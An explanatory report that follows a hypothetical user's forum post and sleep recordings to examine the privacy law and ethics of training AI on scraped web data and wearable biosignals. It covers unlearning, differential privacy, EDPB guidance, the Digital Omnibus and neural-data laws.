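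In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. The models retained about 21% of the material they should have forgotten. When the researchers stored the models' parameters less precisely, as developers routinely do to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had apparently hidden much of the material instead of removing it.

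An output filter checks each of the model's answers and blocks those that contain, for example, Marta's home address. The model itself stays the same. A company can install a filter quickly, and the EDPB lists filters among the measures that can reduce risk. But a filter on her name would also block answers about other people with the same name, and a filter on her exact words would miss a paraphrase. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can also run the model without the filter.

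Since so little works reliably afterwards, developers may do better to limit each person's influence during training. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Let D be a dataset that includes Marta's data, let D′ be the same dataset without them, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. For every set S of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

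and the same inequality with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including Marta can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so it hardly matters to her whether she is in the data. If ε is 8, the factor is almost 3,000, and the guarantee alone promises her very little.

Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training, which makes the model less accurate. For large models, a strict limit often reduces accuracy too much, so developers choose a looser one. The looser limit may protect people better than the formula guarantees, but only tests can indicate how much better. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said which limits are strict enough. The guarantee must also cover everything a person contributed. If it covers only one night of Marta's recordings, a model could still learn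 a lot about her from a year of them. Whether any of this would satisfy a request for erasure is legally unsettled.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can sometimes make a company delete models built from personal data, which an individual cannot do. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over allegations that it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models derived from customer videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

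These orders take away what a company gained from the data, which a fine may not do. If Everalbum had only had to delete the photos, it could have kept using a model it might never have been able to build honestly. But the FTC acts against misconduct, so Marta could not get such an order just because she changed her mind about a use she had properly agreed to.

European regulators have a similar power. According to the EDPB, they can order a company to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would be enough. They could plausibly order the deletion of a sleep model built entirely on recordings that its maker had no right to use. Deleting a general-purpose assistant because of one forum thread would almost certainly be disproportionate,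 since millions of people may rely on it and the thread may have had no measurable effect on the model.

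## Personal data scraped from the public web

Marta can do little about her forum thread once a company has trained on it, so her protection depends mostly on what companies are allowed to copy from the web. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most frontier systems, but they can examine public datasets drawn from the same web pages.

### What an audit found in CommonPool

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images for training AI. The collection's curators found the images through Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022. They released links and captions rather than the images, so each user downloads the images from the original sites. The curators intended the dataset for academic research, but their licence also permits commercial use.

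In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the dataset. Software flagged entries that seemed to contain names, identity numbers or personal documents. The researchers checked flagged entries manually, because such software often mistakes a random string of digits for an account number.

To count résumés, the researchers ran a keyword search that returned 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible and obviously fictional documents left 805. For 168 of these, the researchers found a public profile, usually on LinkedIn, that matched the document on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. They multiplied this by a thousand to estimate 168,000 for the full dataset, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 after allowing for sampling error. Most of the 168 included contact details. Some mentioned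 a disability or a criminal record, and some exposed information about other people, such as referees or the writer's children.

The sample also contained credit cards, passports, driving licences and American social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

CommonPool's download tool blurs faces by default. To test the blurring, the researchers ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images. It found a face in 1,445 images where the dataset's own detector had found none, and 854 of these showed real people. At that rate, the full dataset would contain 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces, although most of the faces are tiny.

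Only about one entry in 76,000 is an identifiable résumé, but a collection this large still contains more than a hundred thousand of them. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers searched mainly in English and counted only people they could match to a public profile. The audit did not measure how much personal information the text corpora of language models contain. Many of those corpora also come from Common Crawl, so they probably include similar details, but developers filter them in different ways.

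Some of the material was no longer on the public web. About 21% of the links in the sample failed, and in roughly a fifth of those cases the website refused access. One site that supplied 0.4% of the entries, or about 50 million in the full dataset, now shows a login screen. Anyone who downloaded its pictures earlier may still have them.

### Is publishing a form of consent?

Defenders of scraping often reply that the data were already public. They argue that someone who freely makes a text available to everyone accepts that others will learn from it, and that training a model is one way of learning. On this view, Marta agreed when she posted her thread on a public site, knowing that strangers would read it, and asking her again would be a formality. Research ethics sometimes treats public data similarly. The ethics board at Hong and colleagues' university did not consider their audit human-subjects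 research, because the dataset came from the web.

Publishing is not informed consent by the standard that sensor researchers accept. Nobody told Marta about AI training, and if she wrote her thread before chatbots became popular, she could hardly have guessed that it would be used that way. She also has no practical way to withdraw. Much of the personal data on the web was posted by someone other than the person it describes. The child in the hospital bed published nothing, and neither did the referees on a stranger's résumé. In one case the researchers traced a social security number to a social media account in its owner's name, but CommonPool had taken the image from a different site, so deleting the original would have made no difference.

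A weaker and more plausible claim is that people who publish something give up part of their control over it, even if they have not consented to every use. Someone who posts a public restaurant review cannot reasonably complain when a stranger quotes it. How much control Marta gave up depends on where she wrote and for whom.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, around this point. She argues that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than being simply private or public, and that passing it on violates privacy if doing so breaks those norms. Each norm has five parts: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient tells a doctor about insomnia in confidence, so a doctor who told the patient's employer would break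 the norm. Training on Marta's thread changes several of these parts.

| Part of the norm | A forum member reads the thread | A developer trains on the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marta | Marta |
| Sender | Marta | A crawler's operator, without her knowledge |
| Recipient | People who sleep badly, and anyone else who looks | A company, and possibly the users of its model |
| Kind of information | Her account of her insomnia | The same account, among billions of other pages |
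| Terms | Readers may reply and learn from it | The company may keep a copy and sell a service it helped to build |

Hong and colleagues connect this to what legal scholars call practical obscurity. Marta's thread was open to everyone, but few people would have found it. A company that gathers scattered posts into one collection removes that protection, even though each post was already public.

Norms change, however. Search engines also copied pages whose writers had not expected it, and few people now want them to stop. Nissenbaum allows for such changes. She at first treats a new practice that breaks an established norm as a violation, then asks whether it serves important values, including the purposes of the original setting, better than the old practice did.

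Developers therefore have a reasonable argument for training on support forums. People describe their insomnia on a forum partly to help others who cannot sleep, and an assistant trained on thousands of such threads might help many more of them. But the same training could also help a model infer from someone's messages that they are ill, which would be useful to an insurer but not to the forum's members. Because one general-purpose model can do both, contextual integrity cannot be used to approve or reject a whole web corpus. It is still a good reason to handle a support forum more carefully than a company's press releases, and to leave out passports altogether.

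There is little survey evidence on what people expect. In 2018 Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published a survey of 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers might use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers varied with who was doing the research and what it was about, as Nissenbaum's theory predicts. But the survey concerned academic research and came before ChatGPT. People who post today may be more likely to expect scraping but no happier about it.

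American law gives publication more weight than European law does. California's privacy act does not cover information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe someone lawfully made public. Oregon has a similar exception, but the GDPR has no equivalent. Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scrapers cannot have the required reasonable basis because they cannot distinguish a deliberately public post from one meant for a small group. Courts and regulators may not read the exception so narrowly.

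### Why the legal basis is seldom consent

The most detailed European guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which the board adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026. It applies to private organisations that scrape other people's websites to train generative AI or that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped.

The EDPB thinks consent will most probably not be available as a legal basis for scraping. A scraper has no direct relationship with the people whose data it collects and usually cannot identify them all, let alone ask them first. The EDPB also says that putting personal data on an open page does not amount to consent to scraping for a specific purpose. Some people do not know that their data are online.

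A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. The EDPB says that the absence of this file is not consent either. This seems right, because Marta does not run the forum and could not have added the file. But the EDPB expects developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt or through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

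### The three-step test

Private developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interest, which requires a legitimate aim, necessity and a balancing test. The EDPB accepts that building a conversational assistant can be a legitimate aim. For the necessity condition, it expects developers to consider less intrusive methods, such as narrower collection, pseudonymised data, or synthetic data generated by computer to replace real records.

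The necessity condition could limit scraping a good deal if regulators applied it strictly. Developers can nearly always argue that more text makes a better model, and the EDPB accepts that they may train on large volumes of data, but a large corpus need not contain much personal data. Hong and colleagues doubt that anyone could show that using 136,000 people's résumés is necessary to train a model that matches images with captions.

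In the balancing test, the EDPB considers how sensitive the data are, how many people they concern and what the consequences might be. It worries that people who know about indiscriminate scraping may censor themselves, and that developers cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model. A developer can improve its position with safeguards beyond those the law requires, such as skipping pages that require a login, publishing an updated list of the sites it scrapes, or letting people register their usernames on an opt-out list before collection starts.

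In one of the draft's examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, without extra measures against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In the other, a company developing a text system could generally rely on it if it used only open pages whose content the people concerned had clearly made public. The company would also have to respect copyright, limit memorisation, name its sources and help people exercise their rights.

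A crawl of the whole web would not match that second description. News articles, for example, are mostly about people who did not write them. The EDPB does not say that a developer must meet every part of the description, so it is unclear how closely an ordinary web corpus must match it.

### What people can reasonably expect

People's reasonable expectations also count in the balancing test. The EDPB illustrates this with two content-sharing platforms. The first is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen, so they can reasonably expect third parties to scrape their data to develop AI models. Users cannot reasonably expect this on the second, which uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow anyone to develop AI models with their data.

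Marta's forum may not have told its users anything about reuse when she wrote her thread. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB considers people more likely to expect reuse of something they made visible to everyone, but says they cannot always expect every use by every company. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Marta should have expected this use of a thread about insomnia that she wrote years ago for other people who slept badly.

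The examples also do not cover a platform that changes its policy. A warning that the forum added last year would not change what Marta expected when she wrote the thread. If the forum banned AI crawlers last year, a company that had already copied the thread might argue that the ban came too late. It would be fairer to judge her expectations by what the forum said when she posted, and to treat a later ban as a reason not to start training on the old copy.

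A warning also does little for users who object to scraping, since they can avoid scraping only by not posting. The EDPB acknowledges elsewhere in the draft that informing people is not enough to make a use reasonably expected. Yet in its open platform example, the warning seems to be an important part of why the use is reasonably expected.

### Websites that withdraw permission

More websites now restrict scraping. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who study training data, audited 14,000 web domains that supply AI corpora. It found that between 2023 and 2024, restrictions put at least 5% of all tokens in C4, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl, fully off limits, along with at least 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. Restrictions have probably spread since. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which manages traffic for a large share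 of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

These restrictions work only if crawlers obey them. Hong and colleagues found that CommonPool's download tool followed instructions attached to individual images but ignored robots.txt. A site's terms of service may also forbid what its robots.txt file allows. *Consent in Crisis* attributes such conflicts to web protocols that were not designed for AI training. It also warns that the restrictions will make the available data less diverse and less current, for academic researchers as well as companies.

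A site owner's decision to block crawlers is weak evidence of what the site's users want, because the owner may be blocking them in order to sell the users' posts. Reddit, for example, has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. If Marta's forum did the same, a developer could respect every robots.txt file and still train on her thread without her agreement.

### Notice to people nobody can contact

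Even when a company does not need consent, the GDPR normally requires it to tell people that it has obtained their data from another source. There is an exception if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB thinks the exception could apply to a developer that collects forum and social media posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, from thousands or millions of people. The exception would not apply to a developer that collects two years of recent discussions among 5,000 members of a closed group, with their names and email addresses, so that developer should write to each member.

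A developer that relies on the exception must still publish a notice that identifies its sources as precisely as possible. The EDPB considers it good practice to include a searchable list of the scraped pages' addresses and collection dates. Marta could look up her thread in such a list, which she cannot do in the companies' training summaries. The EDPB also warns companies not to rely on the exception routinely unless they are processing data for research, archiving or statistics. Commercial developers that scrape the whole web would presumably have to rely on it every time.

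People who do find their data may still have trouble getting it removed. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset, and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset contained only links.

### Sensitive data that scrapers collect by accident

Marta's thread concerns her health, so a developer also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. This might include what Marta wrote about her own insomnia but would not include her sister's description of it, and a crawler cannot reliably tell the two apart.

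The EDPB accepts that developers will collect some sensitive data despite their precautions. It looks to *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a result when someone asks for its removal. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning could apply to AI training under four conditions:

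- the processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways;
- the developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and does not intend to process them;
- the developer cannot readily tell whether, or to what extent, it is collecting such data, and so cannot prevent it;
- the developer does what it can to keep the data from spreading.

To meet the last condition, a developer has to filter its sources beforehand, delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, test whether anyone can extract them from the model, and monitor the model's answers after release. It should also delete such data when someone makes a plausible request.

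The comparison with search engines is doubtful because a search engine can remove a link after Marta complains, while a developer that has already trained a model would mostly have to rely on output filters, which have limits. The EDPB tells developers to decide case by case whether the comparison holds. But rejecting it altogether would make nearly all broad crawls unlawful under Article 9, because almost any of them will pick up information about someone's illness or religion.

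### The Cologne ruling on Meta

Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU unless those users objected. The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to prevent this, but the court refused on 23 May.

The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that less intrusive means would not serve that interest equally well, and that users' interests did not outweigh it. It relied partly on the fact that anyone could already find the posts with a search engine. It also considered that Meta would leave out identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private before training began.

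The judgment supports legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, but it is of limited help to companies that scrape other people's sites. It was a preliminary decision by one regional court, and Meta could notify its own users weeks in advance and offer them an objection form, which a crawler's operator usually cannot do for someone like Marta. Meta's notices also do not help people who appear in a friend's post but have no account. The EDPB's draft on scraping does not apply to a company's own user data.

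### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for using personal data in AI. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The proposal is not yet law, and its text could still change.

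The Council had changed its position. In April the member states opposed the article on AI, even though the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had supported it in February on condition that it included safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). The idea returned in a draft of 21 May, according to *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026).

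The Council's Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the balancing test would remain because it is part of that legal basis. A training corpus could contain sensitive data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This resembles the EDPB's approach, but companies would no longer need to compare themselves with a search engine.

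Supporters expect the package to make compliance cheaper and European businesses more competitive. The Council of the EU says it aims to cut unnecessary administrative costs and make more data available while keeping the highest standard of protection. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest for training, but this has been legally disputed, and a clear rule would reduce the uncertainty.

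The privacy organisation noyb, which Max Schrems founded, calls the change "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the Council's text would automatically treat AI companies' interests as overriding people's rights, even for people who were never their customers and for posts from decades ago. noyb expects large American companies to benefit most, since they hold the most data. It adds that the safeguards in the article, including the right to object, already apply.

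noyb probably goes too far in calling the processing automatically lawful. If the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen reports, a regulator could still decide that Marta's interests outweigh a particular developer's. But noyb is right that the safeguards would add little for scraped data, because people can already object to processing that relies on legitimate interest. An article that singles out AI might also make regulators and courts more reluctant to rule against developers, even if the test stayed the same on paper.

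The Commission also wanted to make it easier to reuse data for research by confirming in law that such reuse does not need the five-factor test. Its proposed definition of scientific research could include work with commercial aims. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the Council's first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the definition. Without a definition in the final law, regulators would continue to decide what counts as research.

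White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. But under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. Cornelißen advises companies that buy pseudonymised training data to watch this provision closely. If a laboratory obtained Marta's coded phone logs and had no means of identifying her, it might be able to train on them without the GDPR applying.

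*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent, while 20% supported it. Their opposition is notable because they would apply the new rules, which could make their work simpler, but the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

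Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. Cornelißen reports that the German government was mainly concerned about trade secrets, so its vote does not show that it opposed AI training. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission.

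## Data from watches, headbands and other wearables

Unlike a crawler's operator, which has only a username for Marta, the maker of her headband has her email address, an account in her name and an app that she opens most mornings. It could therefore ask her directly whether it may train a model on her sleep recordings. It also has a strong reason to want them, because developers can now train models on body signals that nobody has labelled.

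### Learning from signals without labels

The need for labels used to limit how much data a developer could train on. Hanley and colleagues note that specialists may spend days reviewing brain recordings to find a few seconds or minutes of relevant activity, and that good practice often requires several experts to agree. A typical epilepsy detector might therefore be trained on about 80 hours of EEG, compared with more than 40,000 hours for BrainWave, a foundation model for brain signals.

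Many of these models learn by masked prediction. The developer hides short stretches of a recording, and the model predicts each one from what came before and after it. The training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the average squared error

(1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where n is the number of hidden readings, xᵢ is a real reading and x̂ᵢ is the model's prediction of it. Suppose Marta's heart rate falls from 62 to 57 beats a minute as she drifts off, and the developer hides two readings in between, 60 and 59. If the model predicts 63 and 58, it is wrong by 3 and 1, so the average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. To reduce that error across many thousands of people, the model has to pick up how hearts behave when their owners fall asleep, climb stairs or run a fever. Nobody needs to label anything, because the recording already contains the right answers.

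Apple's researchers used a different method, contrastive learning, for their model of pulse and heart signals. They trained it to represent two recordings of the same person, made at different times, as similar to each other and different from other people's recordings. Apple wanted to predict health, but this comes close to training a model to recognise individuals.

A developer needs few labelled examples to adapt the pretrained model to a task. According to Hanley and colleagues, BrainWave needed only five examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease accurately. After learning to detect seizures from a Czech hospital's recordings, it also detected them in recordings from the Mayo Clinic in the United States without further training.

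Hanley and colleagues argue that the old need for labels protected people who contributed data. A dataset with labelled seizures was useful mainly for software about seizures, so participants could roughly foresee how their data would be used, even if the consent form was loosely worded. Foundation models remove that limit, so the same recordings can now help build a diagnostic tool or a product that tracks employees' stress, and only promises or laws can rule out either use.

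### What Apple's volunteers and Google's customers agreed to

*Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), by Abbaspourazad and colleagues at Apple, describes a model trained on pulse and heart signals collected from about 141,000 people over roughly three years. In 2025 Apple's researchers published another model, trained on more than 2.5 billion hours of behavioural data, such as measures of activity and mobility, from about 162,000 people. They tested it on 57 health-related tasks.

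These people had all volunteered for the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which Apple runs with Brigham and Women's Hospital and the American Heart Association. When Apple announced the study in 2019, it said the researchers would examine how heart rate and signals such as walking pace relate to falls, hospital stays, heart health and quality of life. Volunteers gave informed consent in an app and could control which types of data they shared.

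Apple could not have told volunteers in 2019 that it would train a foundation model, because researchers only began using that term in 2021. But a model that predicts heart disease from a pulse is close to what they signed up for. Other uses of the same model might not be. For example, a volunteer who wanted to help cardiologists has not clearly agreed to a commercial feature that estimates mood.

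For *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (Narayanswamy et al., 2024), Google used masked prediction to train a model on up to 40 million hours of minute-by-minute data from more than 165,000 people who wore its watches. The data included heart rate, skin temperature and movement. The paper reports that the wearers had consented to the use of their data for research and for developing new health and wellness products and services.

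That wording at least discloses that Google may build products with people's data. It doesn't specify what kind of model Google will train or what the model might infer, so it would probably fall short of the description CNIL expects of a general-purpose system. Apple gave its volunteers a clearer account of the purpose. Still, both companies obtained some form of agreement from well over 100,000 people.

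### Fifty thousand hours of Muse recordings

The Canadian company Interaxon sells the Muse headband, which measures brain activity during sleep and meditation. In November 2026, the magazine *Science* published an investigation of such companies, conducted with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network. It found that Interaxon had trained a brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of users' EEG recordings without explicitly telling them, as Bradbury (2026) recounts in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*.

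Interaxon trains machine-learning models on de-identified data. It removed names and email addresses from the recordings before training, but disclosed the practice in its privacy policy only after *Science* asked about it. "We agree users should be explicitly informed," the company said in a response quoted by Tom's Hardware in *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*.

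In a June 2025 press release, Muse announced a "Foundational Brain Model" and compared it to the models behind ChatGPT. Muse said the model was based on a dataset of more than 1 billion minutes of brain activity from over 16 million sessions. Interaxon's staff also gave a talk, listed by Microsoft, about self-supervised learning and the extensive neural data from consumers' use of the headbands. Journalists, investors and researchers could therefore have learned about the training more than a year before users could read about it in the privacy policy.

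A billion minutes is about 16.7 million hours, over 300 times the 50,000 hours that *Science* reported. The company may have trained on a small part of its collection, or the two figures may describe different versions of the model. The difference matters to users because the smaller amount could have come from a few thousand people, while the larger would probably include data from nearly everyone who had ever used a Muse.

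The press release also shows that the purpose had moved far beyond a morning sleep report. Interaxon said the model could group people by brain patterns that may reflect early cognitive decline, and that developers could adapt it for mental health and digital therapies without costly new datasets. Under the GDPR's compatibility test, this is closer to the general health model that Marta's headband maker considered than to a better sleep-staging model. Such work may well help patients, but Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) cautions that the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's model can detect neurological events such as seizures.

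| | Apple's heart study | Google's watches | Muse headbands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the model | Pulse and heart signals from about 141,000 people | Up to 40 million hours from more than 165,000 people | About 50,000 hours of brain recordings |
| Why people supplied the data | They joined a research study | They wore a watch and agreed to research and development | They wanted reports on their sleep or meditation |
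| What the company told them | It was studying heart health and movement | It would develop new health and wellness products | Nothing explicit about AI training until *Science* asked |

Interaxon was right to revise its policy, but the revision does little for people whose recordings it had already used. A company can post a notice without getting users' consent, and someone who bought a headband two years ago has little reason to reread the privacy policy. The FTC warned companies in February 2024 that quietly changing their terms to permit AI training on data they had already collected could be unfair or deceptive. Interaxon would also find it hard to remove any one person's influence from the model.

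### What other companies promise

Interaxon is probably not unusual. According to Bradbury, *Science* reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data and found only six that explicitly promised not to sell it. More than two-thirds allowed brain data to pass to a buyer of the company. Eleven had a privacy policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had no policy at all.

An earlier review, *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), found similar problems. It examined the policies of 30 consumer companies for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, and concluded that 29 appeared to have access to users' brain data without meaningful limits. The two reviews covered different companies and addressed different questions, so they do not show whether practice got better or worse between 2024 and 2026. Both also examined companies'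 documents rather than what the companies did. A company that reserves a right to sell recordings may never do so, and nothing in Interaxon's old policy indicated what the company was actually doing.

Some makers promise more, such as Neurable, whose headphones read brain activity. It says it asks users to opt in to the collection of sensitive data, for a limited time, and will not take away functions without consent. Yet Neurable's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to share aggregated, de-identified or anonymised data with third parties for lawful business purposes, including improving its services. A user who carefully decides whether to opt in might not realise that the company can treat de-identified data differently. The Muse recordings were also de-identified, so companies should ask users about such data too.

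### Explicit consent under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and for a commercial wearable that exception will usually be explicit consent. The user must clearly state that she agrees to a specified purpose, for instance by ticking a box. Continuing to wear a headband after the maker changes its policy is not explicit consent. Legitimate interest, which developers rely on for web data, is not an exception under Article 9.

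Health data include any personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this definition broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even when the medicines needed no prescription. A year of Marta's brain recordings, which show her insomnia, would almost certainly count too, but it is less clear whether a single day's step count would.

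If some of the 50,000 hours of Muse recordings came from users in the EU, Interaxon would have needed such an exception to train on them. Users could hardly have given explicit consent to a use Interaxon had not disclosed. Removing names and email addresses would not have been enough unless it made the recordings anonymous, which is doubtful because the signal differs so much between people.

Chile's Supreme Court has already enforced a similar rule against Emotiv, an American headset maker. Guido Girardi, a former senator, sued the company over brain data from its Insight headset. The court ruled that Emotiv needed express consent to use such data for scientific research, and that it could not use information collected for one purpose for another without the owner's knowledge and approval. As Open Forum reports in *Your brain for sale*, the court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and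 banned sales of the headset in Chile until the company revised its policies. The court based its decision on the constitutional right to mental integrity.

### When refusing has a price

Consent must also be freely given. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, regulators and courts must consider whether a company makes a service depend on consent to processing that the service does not need. According to the regulation's preamble, people should be able to agree to one use and refuse another, and to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. Marta should therefore be able to refuse to let her data be used for training and still get her sleep reports.

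In July 2026, Samsung Health showed users a consent toggle with a warning about data deletion. Samsung issued a clarification a day later. Whether consent to such a toggle is voluntary depends most on which data the company would delete.

Suppose Marta's headband app offered the same choice. If refusing erased the three years of sleep reports that she shows to her doctor, the deletion would be a penalty, and many people would agree just to keep their records. Erasing only the company's training copy of her recordings would carry out her wishes. The company might need her consent to hold health data at all, in which case it would have to delete something when she withdrew that consent. It would then need separate switches for storing her reports and for training.

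If an ambiguous warning makes users think they will lose their history unless they agree, they will feel pressured even if the company never meant to delete it. Correcting the warning later does not make their earlier agreement freely given, so the company should ask for their consent again.

### The gaps in American law

Device makers now sell headsets and other products that read brain and muscle signals at commercial scale, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) describes American law and companies' terms of service as struggling to catch up. The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle data for them. It does not generally bind companies that sell headbands directly to customers. If someone had one EEG in hospital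 and recorded another at home with a headband, HIPAA would protect only the hospital's recording, although both might reveal much the same information. That protection ends once the hospital has de-identified the recording.

The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive uses of brain data, and that its Health Breach Notification Rule probably applies too. That rule requires companies outside HIPAA that keep people's health records to notify those people of breaches, including disclosures they did not authorise. It would help a user whose recordings leaked or went to an advertiser, but it does not clearly cover a company that trains a model on them on its own servers.

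Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent for a specified purpose before it collects or uses health data, unless it needs the data to provide what the customer asked for. Health data includes vital signs and measurements of bodily functions. A company cannot get this consent through general terms of use or a misleading design, and it needs separate consent to share the data. Individuals can sue over violations. The act seems to suit wearables well, but it does not cover data that a company has properly de-identified.

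Four states had laws that specifically regulate neural data by October 2025, according to Mathews (2025), in *Neurotech Laws and Legislation Update*. Colorado, California and Connecticut had amended their consumer privacy laws, and Montana had amended its genetic privacy law. The duties they impose include purpose limitation, data minimisation, and either consent or a right to opt out. But the definitions differ:

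- Colorado protects neural data as a kind of biological data, which the law covers only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. A maker that trains a sleep model might argue that it has no such intention.
- California protects measurements of nervous system activity but not information that a company infers from other signals. An estimate of stress from someone's heart rate would therefore not be neural data.
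- Connecticut covers only the central nervous system, which leaves out a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm.

A person could therefore be equally worried about two devices but have rights over the data from only one. Hanley and colleagues add that it is unclear whether each of these laws covers inferences as well as raw signals. The laws mostly apply to consumer products, so they do not cover research archives or clinical records. Writers could sue AI companies for copyright infringement, but a brain recording is not an expressive work, so copyright does not protect it. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court also refused to recognise a patient's property rights in cells that researchers had used to develop a commercial product.

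### Hospital recordings decades later

There is no equivalent of the open web for brain data, so developers train brain foundation models on hospital and research archives combined with recordings from their own consumer products. Hanley and colleagues give the example of the EEG collection of Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, which includes seizure recordings that the hospital collected from over 14,000 patients in the early 2000s. The collection is open to researchers, and developers have used it to train several of the leading brain foundation models.

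Companies also use the Temple recordings. Emotiv trained a foundation model on them and on its own data. Neurosity, another headset company, has openly released a model built with the recordings and probably with data from its own device. A person who had an EEG in Philadelphia after a seizure twenty years ago may therefore have contributed data to a consumer product made by a company that did not exist at the time.

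Some reuse of this kind is compatible with the patient's trust. Training software to detect seizures more reliably is close to the original purpose of the recording, and many patients would presumably approve. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, affects about one person in a million each year, so no single hospital could collect enough cases to train a detector, but a model that had already learned from many archives might need only a few cases. Older recordings may also make models fairer if they come from people who don't buy headbands. Hanley and colleagues cite classifiers for Parkinson's disease that were 81% accurate for men but only 64% accurate for women.

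The terms on which people gave their data vary widely. Some archives restrict reuse, while others rely on people having agreed to uses such as "future research on health and disease". A developer might train a model on both epilepsy recordings that patients gave for medical research and a meditation company's recordings, to which users granted broad rights in the terms of service. If the developer then releases the model publicly, it is unclear which group's terms should bind the people who download it.

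Hanley and colleagues propose safeguards that developers could adopt immediately:

- Anyone collecting new brain data for such models should tell people explicitly about general-purpose pretraining and about possible commercial and non-medical uses, instead of referring vaguely to future research.
- Before using an old dataset, developers should read the original consent terms. If these did not contemplate foundation models, developers should leave the dataset out unless they obtain further authorisation or have a robust justification.
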